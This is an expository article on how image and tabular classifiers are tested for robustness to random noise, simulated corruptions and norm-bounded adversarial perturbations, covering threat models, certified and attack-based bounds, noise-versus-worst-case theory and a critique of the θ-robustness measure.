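# Evaluating neural network robustness to noisy and adversarial inputs

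## What a robustness test measures

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. For example, a neural network that reads road signs should recognise a stop sign in light fog, in a photo from a cheap camera, and after someone has tampered with the image. A high score on ordinary test data does not guarantee robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues pointed out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that even when a network outperforms people, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing by slightly altering its inputs.

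The simplest model to test is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A photograph of a stop sign, 224 pixels on each side, reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, because every pixel has three colour values, each from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The correct label, y, is "stop sign". A test set is a collection of labelled photographs kept out of training, and clean accuracy is the share of them that the network labels correctly when they are unaltered. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the 2010s, mislabelled 23.9% of unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, which gives a clean accuracy of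 76.1%.

A perturbation is a random or deliberate change to an input that should not change the correct output. Random noise is the simplest kind. Adding a small random number, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, to each of the 150,528 values makes the stop sign grainy. The noise does not depend on the network. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, scale the noise to the natural spread of each input feature, run the network, and record how much the error grows. Their test does not require looking inside the network.

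A corruption simulates a natural degradation of the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich programmed 15 of them, each at five levels of severity. A picture of the stop sign might be given motion blur from a fast-moving camera, frost on the lens, JPEG compression artefacts, or fog generated separately for each image. Their list also includes Gaussian noise, as a stand-in for poor light, so the categories of noise and corruption overlap somewhat.

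An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change designed to make a particular network fail. On the photograph it may look like the same faint grain, but each small change helps push the score for "speed limit" above the score for "stop sign". A taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists this confusion among the well-known cases, and uses the term "evasion attack" for any attempt to fool a trained model by modifying its input.

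### How large a change, and who makes it

An attacker who could change the picture without limit could replace the stop sign with a different sign, and the network would be right to change its answer. Testers therefore limit the size of the change. The perturbation, δ, is the full list of 150,528 differences between the new picture and the old. A norm turns that list into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the tester allows.

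A common budget for small images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. If all 150,528 values of the stop sign image move that far, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 12.2. If instead one value moves from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, both norms equal 1. The faint change across the whole image is therefore much smaller than the single-value change in the ℓ∞ norm, but much larger in the ℓ2 norm.

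Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, set out the general relation. For an input made of d numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

For the stop sign, √d is about 388. Any change with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε also has an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε, but a change with an ℓ∞ norm of ε can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 388ε. A network that withstands all changes with an ℓ∞ norm up to ε therefore also withstands all changes with an ℓ2 norm up to ε. The reverse does not follow, so an ε means very little without its norm.

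Norms are also a crude measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph one pixel to the left makes no visible difference, but it changes the values along every sharp edge enormously. Göpfert and colleagues add that whether a person can spot a given change depends on the picture, which no norm takes into account. Carlini and colleagues accepted that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defended them because the definition is precise and a network that fails under tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That seems right, but it applies only to networks that fail. Passing a norm-bounded test is little evidence that a network can handle a realistic change such as a sticker on a sign.

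The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide these into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label at all (an untargeted attack) or one wrong label in particular, such as "speed limit" (a targeted attack). The capability is usually the norm and ε. Knowledge runs from white-box access, where the attacker has the network's full design and its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker does not. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, split black-box access further:

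- The attacker sends in pictures and reads back the score for each label.
- The attacker sends in pictures and reads back only the winning label.
- The attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, fools that, and hopes the same picture fools the real one.

Someone attacking a model that a company hosts in the cloud may well start with black-box access, but testers mostly assume white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that white-box access gives the most accurate measurement of a defence because it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues borrow an older reason from cryptography, which is that designs leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails when that happens.

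### Whether it can fail, and how often

Given a norm and a budget, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly under every allowed change:

RA(ε) = Pr( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

The probability is over labelled inputs (x, y), and a test set gives an estimate of it. The allowed changes include no change at all, so a picture the network already misclassifies counts as a failure. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

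Failure probability belongs to a different kind of test. Pick a distribution q of perturbations, such as Gaussian noise with a stated σ. For one photograph x with correct label y,

PF(x) = Pr( f(x + δ) ≠ y ), with δ drawn at random from q

Failure probability is the chance that a random change to an input makes the network fail, and averaging it over a test set gives a figure for the network as a whole. If one random change in a million makes the network read a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the failure probability for that photograph is 0.000001. In robust accuracy, the photograph counts as a failure if the budget of allowed changes covers that one, just like a photograph that the network gets wrong half the time.

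Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, objected to the yes-or-no verdict because, once a counterexample is found, it doesn't show how robust the network is, and because most applications tolerate some small risk. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, agrees and argues that worst-case measures suit security, where an attacker is looking for inputs that make the network fail, while probabilities suit safety and reliability, where there is no attacker.

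Carlini and colleagues make a good case that adversarial testing is also useful for safety. Random testing cannot easily distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails one time in a billion, since a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. If a capable attacker searches hard and finds nothing, that is evidence that unforeseen accidents are unlikely too. But when an attacker does find a failure, the discovery alone does not show whether it would occur by chance once a day or never.

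### Closing in from both sides

Testers can estimate failure probability by sampling, at least when failures are common enough to show up, but they can't measure robust accuracy this way. In an ordinary image file, each colour value of the stop sign can take up to 17 settings within a budget of 8/255, so there are roughly 17 to the power of 150,528 permitted pictures. Exact methods avoid checking them one by one, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Testers therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy instead.

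The lower figure comes from proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built for such proofs, defines a verifier as a program that takes the network, an input and a budget, and either proves that no allowed change alters the label or returns "unknown". Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If the verifier is sound, all those inputs are safe within the budget. Some safe inputs will get an "unknown" because the verifier's approximations are too loose.

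The upper figure comes from attack. An attack algorithm hunts for a change within the budget that makes the network fail, and one success settles the matter for that input. A fruitless search settles nothing. Attack-measured accuracy, the share of inputs on which every attack came up empty, is thus only an upper bound, because, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, stronger attacks may exist that nobody has discovered. Together:

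certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack-measured accuracy

In a test on 100 photographs of road signs, a verifier might prove 40 safe and attacks might break 35, including any the network misclassified before the attack. The other 25 are undecided, so robust accuracy on these photographs is between 40% and 65%. A better verifier may raise the lower bound, and a better attack may reduce the upper bound. If a photograph is both proven safe and broken by an attack, there is a bug in the software.

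The gap can be wide, and its width depends as much on the tools as on the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for handwritten digits whose robust accuracy could be at most 48%. A verifier that needs little computation certified 14% of the inputs. One that needs more computation certified only 22%, partly because its calculations failed to converge on some inputs. Running the first verifier, then the second on the remaining inputs, certified 36%. Anyone who saw only the 14% result would have thought the network was much less robust.

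The inequality holds only when both figures refer to the same inputs, norm and budget. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies a system that classifies network traffic as harmless or hostile, compares ℓ2 certificates with ℓ∞ attacks of the same numerical size and labels the comparison a consistency check. The certificates do not cover the corners of the ℓ∞ set, so the certified "lower" figure could exceed the attack-based "upper" one without either being wrong.

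Dong and colleagues count an untargeted attack's successes only among inputs that the network first labeled correctly, so subtracting their attack success rate from 100% can overstate robust accuracy. Suppose the network labels 90 of the 100 photographs correctly before any attack. The 35 failures then consist of 10 original errors and 25 successful attacks, and the attack success rate is 25 out of 90, or 28%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 72%, but the correct upper bound on robust accuracy is 65%.

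The results are also subject to sampling error. The interval from 40% to 65% describes only the 100 photographs tested. As an estimate for all the road signs a car might meet, each end has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, assuming the 100 were a fair sample.

### What must stay stable, and against what

So far "failure" has meant a wrong label, but it can be defined in other ways. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on the European Union's AI Act, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that any robustness result has two parts. The first, "robustness of what", is the aspect of performance that has to stay stable and how much decline is tolerable, and the second, "robustness to what", is the change it has to withstand.

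Robustness tests differ in what they measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure accuracy on their corrupted images, but for milder perturbations they measure whether the network's answer stays the same, right or wrong. A network that calls a stop sign a speed limit sign in every version of a photograph is perfectly stable by that measure, but its robust accuracy on the photograph is zero. Some errors also matter more than others. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that picks videos for children, where letting through one harmful video is worse than blocking several harmless ones. Noise could double the number of harmful videos let through without changing the filter's overall accuracy.

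Two neural networks that look for disease in medical images show why a robustness claim must say what the network is robust to. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its testers ran six adversarial attacks on it at several strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its testers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tried it on American ones. Both groups used the same statistic to measure how well the network separated diseased images from healthy ones before and after the change. The results are still not comparable, because "robust" would mean that the first network could handle deliberately altered images and that the second could handle unaltered images from different patients.

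### From one budget to a curve

The choice of a single ε is also often arbitrary. A robustness curve avoids this choice by plotting error or accuracy against the size of the perturbation. Göpfert and colleagues define the worst-case version as the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under some change of size ε or less. Each photograph then has a breaking point, the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. If the stop sign's breaking point is 0.01, it counts as correct at every ε below 0.01 and as an error from there on. The curve starts at the clean error rate and never falls as ε grows, because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does. Researchers usually can't compute the curve exactly, so they use proofs and attacks to bound it from above and below.

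The shape of a robustness curve, which plots error rate against perturbation size, depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Göpfert and colleagues construct a toy classifier with a curved boundary and place every data point at the same ℓ2 distance from it. The ℓ2 curve jumps from no errors to all errors at that distance, while the ℓ∞ curve for the same classifier and data rises in steps.

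Levene and Harris plot curves for random noise, increasing σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they estimate the level that the network's error stays below with 95% probability. These curves also generally rise, but when the noise is slight, the measured error can fluctuate around its noise-free value because the noise sometimes moves a wrong answer closer to the right one.

The table sets out what each kind of evidence can show in principle.

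| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random-noise tests | An estimate of failure probability under a stated distribution | Failures too rare for the sample; changes that somebody chooses |
| Corruption tests | Average accuracy under the simulated conditions on the list | Conditions missing from the list; how closely the simulation matches real weather or cameras |
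| Attacks | That a failure exists, with the input that causes it; an upper bound on robust accuracy | Whether inputs that survived are safe |
| Proofs | That no change within the budget causes failure on a given input; a lower bound on robust accuracy | Larger or different changes; inputs on which the proof did not succeed |
| Physical trials and field records | How a whole system behaved in conditions that actually occurred | Conditions that have not occurred yet; failures that nobody recorded |

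## Why random noise and worst-case changes give different answers

A network can classify a photograph correctly after nearly any random change and still misclassify it after a deliberate change a tenth as large. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, so little of it usually falls along the one an attacker would choose. This effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier with a linear decision boundary, and much of the theory concerns how well that calculation applies to real networks.

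### A straight boundary

A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each of the d input values by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks the label by the sign of the total, w·x + b. The inputs for which the total is exactly zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface at right angles to the list of weights w. The shortest distance from an input x to the boundary is

r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖2

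An attacker who knows w moves the input straight towards the boundary. A change of length r reaches the boundary, which by convention counts as flipping the label.

With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every value, only the part of the noise that lies along w matters, because the rest slides the input parallel to the boundary. That part is itself a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many values the input has. So

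Pr(flip) = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. The noise as a whole is much longer than its part along w. Its squared length is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, which makes its length about σ√d.

A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Suppose the image is a distance r = 0.5 from the boundary.

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Chance that it flips the label |
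|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 16% |

Noise at σ = 0.1 almost never flips the label, even though it is 11 times as long as the targeted change of length 0.5, which always does. A tester who ran a million noisy copies of this image would have about a 75% chance of seeing no failures. Noise becomes a serious threat only when σ is comparable to r, and its length is then about r√d. For the 224-pixel stop sign, the √d factor is 388. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gave an early statement of this factor for linear classifiers.

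Dimension matters more if the length of the noise stays fixed. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ crosses a flat boundary at distance r with probability at most ½(1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2). With r = 0.5 and δ = 5.54, the bound is 2 in a million for the small image and effectively zero for the stop sign. They also construct a case where the gap between random and worst-case changes disappears, because typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as d grows and random noise keeps causing failures at a steady rate. This fits the formula above, which gives a flip half the time when r = 0.

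### Curved boundaries

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the √d factor still holds if the boundary is flat enough. They measure robustness to noise as the distance along a random direction at which the label changes. They also define a mixed case, in which an attacker finds the smallest successful change that combines m randomly chosen directions. For a linear classifier, this change is roughly √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum, r, with high probability. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible on a large photograph.

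They prove that the same factor holds for curved boundaries, up to constants, if the boundary between each relevant pair of labels is smooth and bends very little. Their curvature κ is one over the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, measured where the fit is tightest. The condition is

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ depends on m and on the desired confidence, and is never below 1. For a single random direction in the example above, the ball needs a radius of at least 5 × 3,072 × 0.5 = 7,680. An all-black and an all-white image of this size are only 55 apart. The condition thus demands a boundary that is practically flat across the whole space of images. It is sufficient rather than necessary, so a network that violates it may still show the √d gap.

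Fawzi and colleagues did not compute κ for real networks, because it is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices, in which the decision boundaries looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. They also tested the predicted factor on four image classifiers, and the measured distances were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This agreement is impressive, but it is weak evidence about pure noise, because the smallest m they tabulated was d/100, which for the larger networks still leaves an attacker about 1,500 directions to combine.

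Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested pure noise. They also dropped the smoothness requirement, which many networks violate because their boundaries are flat pieces joined at creases. Their version requires only that the boundary near each input lie between two parallel planes. On 200 ImageNet photographs, they increased the noise until VGG-19, a mid-2010s image classifier, changed its label for 1.5% of the noisy copies. The √d formula predicted the required noise well, even though they had fitted its one free constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

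The experiments by Sutton and colleagues fit this explanation less well. They trained small networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs. A gradient-based attack, which uses the network's slopes to choose the change, made the networks misclassify about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the successful attack, 0.17% of the images were misclassified at least once. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. If the boundary were flat, their bound would allow at most 0.02% at ten times the length.

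Either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attacks overestimated r. An overestimate seems quite possible, since the attack looked for the smallest successful change along a single direction. If the true distance were half as large, the flat model would predict that nearly every image fails at ten times the attack length. The experiment confirms the gap between noise and attacks, but it gives reason not to treat √d as an exact conversion factor.

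The shape of the boundary matters less as the noise gets weaker. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) uses the classical result that, as σ shrinks towards zero, the nearest error becomes the most likely way for Gaussian noise to cause a failure. A tester could in principle work out r from failure rates under very slight noise, but in practice those failures are too rare to count, as the first row of the table shows.

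### From noise errors to nearby errors

The linear formula also runs backwards. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, its boundary lies at

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative for any μ below one half. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.23. The noisy copies themselves are about 5.5 away from the original, 24 times as far.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that much of this survives for any classifier at all. Let E be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose noisy copies of an image land in E with probability μ. Now grow E by a distance ε in every direction. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, identifies the shape that gains the least probability as it grows: a half-space, meaning everything on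 one side of a flat surface. Any other error set of the same probability gains at least as much, so

Pr( a noisy copy lies within ε of E ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So any network that mislabels 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has an error within 0.23 of at least half of them, regardless of how it was designed or trained.

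The inequality bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, though, not from the clean image. For example, a network could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of the noisy copies would land outside that radius. A typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean image would be 5.71 from one.

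Real networks seem to roughly follow the linear prediction. Ford and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used an attack to search for the error nearest the clean image. In most cases, the distance to that error was close to the predicted 2.33σ. The largest departures came from a network trained on attacked images, whose nearest known errors were farther away than predicted.

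Errors can also be closer to an individual image than the flat model predicts. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the flat model predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, and an attack free to choose any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

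### What follows from passing or failing a noise test

Passing a noise test does not establish adversarial robustness. The image at r = 0.5 would pass nearly any test of practical size at σ = 0.1, but an attacker could flip its label every time. To rule out a flat boundary at 0.5 or closer, a tester would have to show that the failure rate for that one image is below 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues give a more extreme example in which, even under very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the failure rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the smallest change that causes an error to be longer than 5.

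Failing a noise test limits adversarial robustness in three ways, ordered here from most to least certain. First, each misclassified noisy copy is an error at a known distance from the original image, so the original counts as a failure at any ℓ2 budget at least that large. Second, the isoperimetric bound covers much smaller budgets, but only when the noisy copies are themselves the inputs being attacked. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, robust accuracy on those copies is at most 50% at ε = 0.23. Third, 0.23 is also an estimate of the clean image's distance to the nearest error, but this estimate assumes the boundary is nearly flat.

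The failure rate must also be the rate for the individual image. An average of 1% over a test set could come from a few images that fail often, and the distance of 0.23 would then not apply to the others. Ford and colleagues checked the rates of individual images for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000, so the typical noisy copy of these images lay within 0.31 of an error.

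It is less clear whether reducing noise errors makes attacks harder. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moved the nearest errors moderately farther away. Sutton and colleagues found that it barely reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images that an attack could fool and greatly lowered accuracy. The two groups used different networks and different measures, so both could be right.

A network that is robust to small worst-case changes in one norm can also do worse than an ordinary network in random noise. Ford and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that had been trained on attacked images. This training had made it robust to small ℓ∞ changes, apparently by teaching it to round each pixel to black or white. Under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

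### Where the theorems stop

Most of these results measure distance in the ℓ2 norm, and other norms can give very different answers. For a linear classifier, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is r‖w‖2/‖w‖1, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights. If all 3,072 weights are equal in size, an image with r = 0.5 has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.009, or about 2/255, well below the common 8/255 budget. If only one weight is nonzero, the distance is 0.5. Franceschi and colleagues show that in this case the gap between noise and attack disappears for ℓ∞ noise, because the problem effectively has one dimension.

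The analysis also covers Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. In the linear formula, σ then becomes the standard deviation of the noise along w. Noise aligned with w is far more likely to change the classifier's output than its length suggests. The √d factor depends on this alignment being random, which may well not be the case for fog or a dirty lens.

A second family of theorems instead makes assumptions about the data and relies on concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes this as the tendency of most of the probability in a high-dimensional space to lie close to every large enough set. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) recounts that earlier authors applied it to data spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube.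 No matter how a classifier divides such a space into a few sizeable regions, most points lie near a border, so the classifier is vulnerable.

Photographs do not fill a cube evenly, so it is hard to know how much of the argument applies to them. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) finds that a 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke on robustness in regression also depends on how the data are distributed, because its proof assumes the data satisfy isoperimetry. Ford and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the tester chooses the noise distribution and knows that it is Gaussian, but their theorem therefore covers only the noisy copies.

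*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates how far a plane must lie from the centre of a ball of possible input changes to cut off only a share ρ of the ball's volume. In 3,072 dimensions, with a ball of radius 5.54, the required distance is about 0.23 if 1% of changes may cause failures, and the full 5.54 if none may. In the simplified problem the paper analyses, the accuracy that a classifier gives up to keep failures below a small fixed share shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, but the accuracy it gives up to allow no failures does not shrink.

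Also, the relevant dimension may be that of the region of inputs a network accepts as a given class, rather than the number of pixels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates this dimension for several ImageNet networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, which lay farther from randomly generated images. This is a correlation across a handful of networks, but all of them took photographs as input, so input size alone cannot explain the differences.

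Researchers also disagree about whether noise errors and adversarial errors are the same phenomenon, as Ford and colleagues argued. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only changes that kept the image within the task's own family of images eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors. Ford and colleagues' inequality still holds in such a case, but it concerns only how close the errors are, and nearby errors may be a different kind of mistake from those in an ordinary test set.

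*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds this kind of distinction into its definitions by separating how much of the data lies within a given distance of failure from whether a particular procedure can reach those failures. The theory is purely structural and offers no new test, but it is consistent with both results for the image at r = 0.5. A failure lies close to that image, and a targeted change reaches it at once, while Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 would need about 3.5 million tries on average.

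## Tests with random noise and image corruptions

A noise test runs a network on many inputs with random noise added and records the errors, and a corruption test does the same with simulated fog, blur or compression. Both measure common failures well. Rare failures are harder to measure because plain sampling needs more samples as the failure rate falls, and methods that need fewer samples rely on assumptions that testers often can't check.

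### Running a noise test

To test a network that reads road signs through a camera, the tester first picks a noise distribution that resembles the camera's own noise. Besides Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich simulate shot noise and impulse noise. Shot noise exists because light arrives in discrete particles, and it varies with the brightness of the scene. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, corrupts only a few pixels.

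The choice of noise distribution affects the result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs that a network had classified correctly, as part of *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained image classifiers. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, still classified 61.7% of the noisy copies correctly under uniform noise of strength 0.1, but 44.2% under Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength.

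In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) write that an accurate model of real-world noise is unattainable in most cases. They recommend choosing noise that reflects the kinds of change the network should withstand. Noise chosen this way is reasonable for training or comparing networks, but it can't support a claim about how often a network will fail on images from a particular camera.

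Next, the tester sets the strength of the noise. For a single camera, they can photograph a still scene repeatedly and measure how much each pixel varies. Levene and Harris are not modeling a particular sensor, so they multiply σ by each feature's standard deviation in the data. If blood pressure in a data set has a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, σ = 0.1 means noise of 1.8 mmHg. This puts features with different units on a common scale, but the spread between patients is unrelated to the instrument's accuracy. A pixel that is black in every image would also receive no noise, although a real camera adds noise there.

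The number of noisy copies needed per input depends on the purpose of the test. Wang and colleagues found that one copy per input is often enough to estimate the average error over a large test set, because the sampling errors of different inputs cancel out. A few fragile inputs account for most of this average. With uniform noise of strength 0.03, for example, the ResNet-18 network misclassified 2.4% of noisy copies on average. About 5% of the images had a failure probability above 10%, while 90% had one of at most 1%. One copy per image would give a good estimate of the 2.4% average, but finding the fragile images takes many copies of each image.

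The tester then records a loss for every noisy input and repeats the procedure at other values of σ. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The Brier score, which Levene and Harris use for classifiers, compares the network's probabilities with the correct answer. If the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and one wrong digit 0.1, the score is 0.01. If noise changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 0.16, even though the label is still correct. A steep rise in the Brier score can therefore reflect lost confidence as well as new errors.

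### θ-robustness

Levene and Harris, whose paper appeared in June 2026, turn this procedure into a formal measure. They add noise to all n test inputs and compute the mean squared error,

MSE_ε = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − NN(xᵢ + εᵢ))²

where NN(x) is the network's output and yᵢ is the correct value. For classifiers, the Brier score takes its place. Since the noise is random, this error varies from one draw to the next. They define

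ρ(σ, α, NN) = the smallest θ for which Pr(MSE_ε ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

and call the network θ-robust with significance α. A lower θ is better. They set α = 0.05, so θ is the level that the error stays at or below with 95% probability.

A Monte Carlo algorithm approximates θ by repeating the draw many times. With 1,000 draws, for example, it can sort the errors and take the 950th. Levene and Harris estimated θ for values of σ up to 1. For data with several numeric features, they also varied the probability of perturbing each value from 25% to 100%. They left categorical features such as sex unchanged and rounded the noisy values of whole-number features.

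The 95% applies to the average error over the test set, which makes θ a weaker guarantee than it may appear. When each of 1,000 images gets its own noise, this average hardly changes from draw to draw, so θ is close to the mean error. A few images could fail in every draw and barely raise θ.

The experiments covered five data sets, each with its own fully connected network of two or three hidden layers. Two were small regression problems with a single input: US cancer mortality by calendar year from 1990 to 2020, and flu vaccination rates in 31 countries. The other three were classification problems: heart disease from clinical records, breast cancer from measurements of cell nuclei, and handwritten digits from MNIST. Without noise, the networks for these three correctly classified 85.3%, 97.2% and 97.9% of test inputs, respectively.

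Levene and Harris divided θ by the noise-free error to get a robustness curve for each data set, then fitted a Gompertz function, an asymmetric S-shaped curve often used for growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d and a are the lower and upper limits, c is the noise level at which the curve is steepest, and b controls how steep it is. R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) was above 0.99 for every fit. Such high values are unsurprising, since a curve with four adjustable parameters can follow most smooth rising series.

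The table shows the results with noise on every numeric feature. The values for σ = 1 follow from the fitted curves.

| Data set | Records used | σ at which θ is twice the noise-free error | θ at σ = 1, as a multiple of the noise-free error | Overall robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer mortality | 31 | 0.055 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 31 | 0.073 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.303 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
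| Heart disease | 237 | not reached | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.153 | 29 | 0.17 |

The last column is an index that Levene and Harris use to rank the data sets. They rescale every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1, measure the share of the range from σ = 0 to σ = 1 where each curve lies below another, and average that share over all the other curves. By this index, the cancer mortality network is the most robust, although its error doubles sooner than any other network's and grows 94-fold by σ = 1.

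The contradiction arises because rescaling removes the curve's height. The cancer mortality curve has a fitted upper limit of 242 times the noise-free error, and at σ = 1 it is only 39% of the way to that limit, so the index classes it as rising slowly. The doubling point, or the error itself, is a better guide for choosing a network.

Dividing by the noise-free error also favours networks that were already inaccurate without noise. The heart disease network had a noise-free Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.020 for the breast cancer network. At σ = 1, the heaviest noise, the breast cancer network's θ is about 0.105, roughly the same as the heart disease network's noise-free score. The heart disease network had another advantage, because 19 of its 28 inputs were categorical and received no noise.

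Levene and Harris suggest setting the limit on tolerable noise at the doubling point for regression and at the "knee" for classification. The knee is the point of greatest curvature before the steep part of the curve. It is a doubtful acceptance criterion. For MNIST it lies at σ = 0.19, where θ is already 2.8 times the noise-free error, and for breast cancer it lies at zero, so no noise would be tolerable.

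The evidence for the method is also limited. The two regression datasets had only 31 records each, so Levene and Harris tested those networks on their training data and describe them as proofs of concept. The doubling point for cancer mortality corresponds to noise of about half a year in the calendar year, which no sensor would produce. All five networks are tiny by current standards and were tested only with Gaussian noise. The basic procedure would work on a much larger network, but the fitted curves and the ranking may not hold for it.

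### Simulated weather, blur and compression

Tests with Gaussian noise are a poor guide to how a network will handle fog or camera motion. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the ImageNet validation photographs, producing 75 versions of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. They range from barely noticeable to severe enough to nearly destroy the image. Because everyone tests on the same corrupted files, developers cannot choose the form of each corruption that best suits their network.

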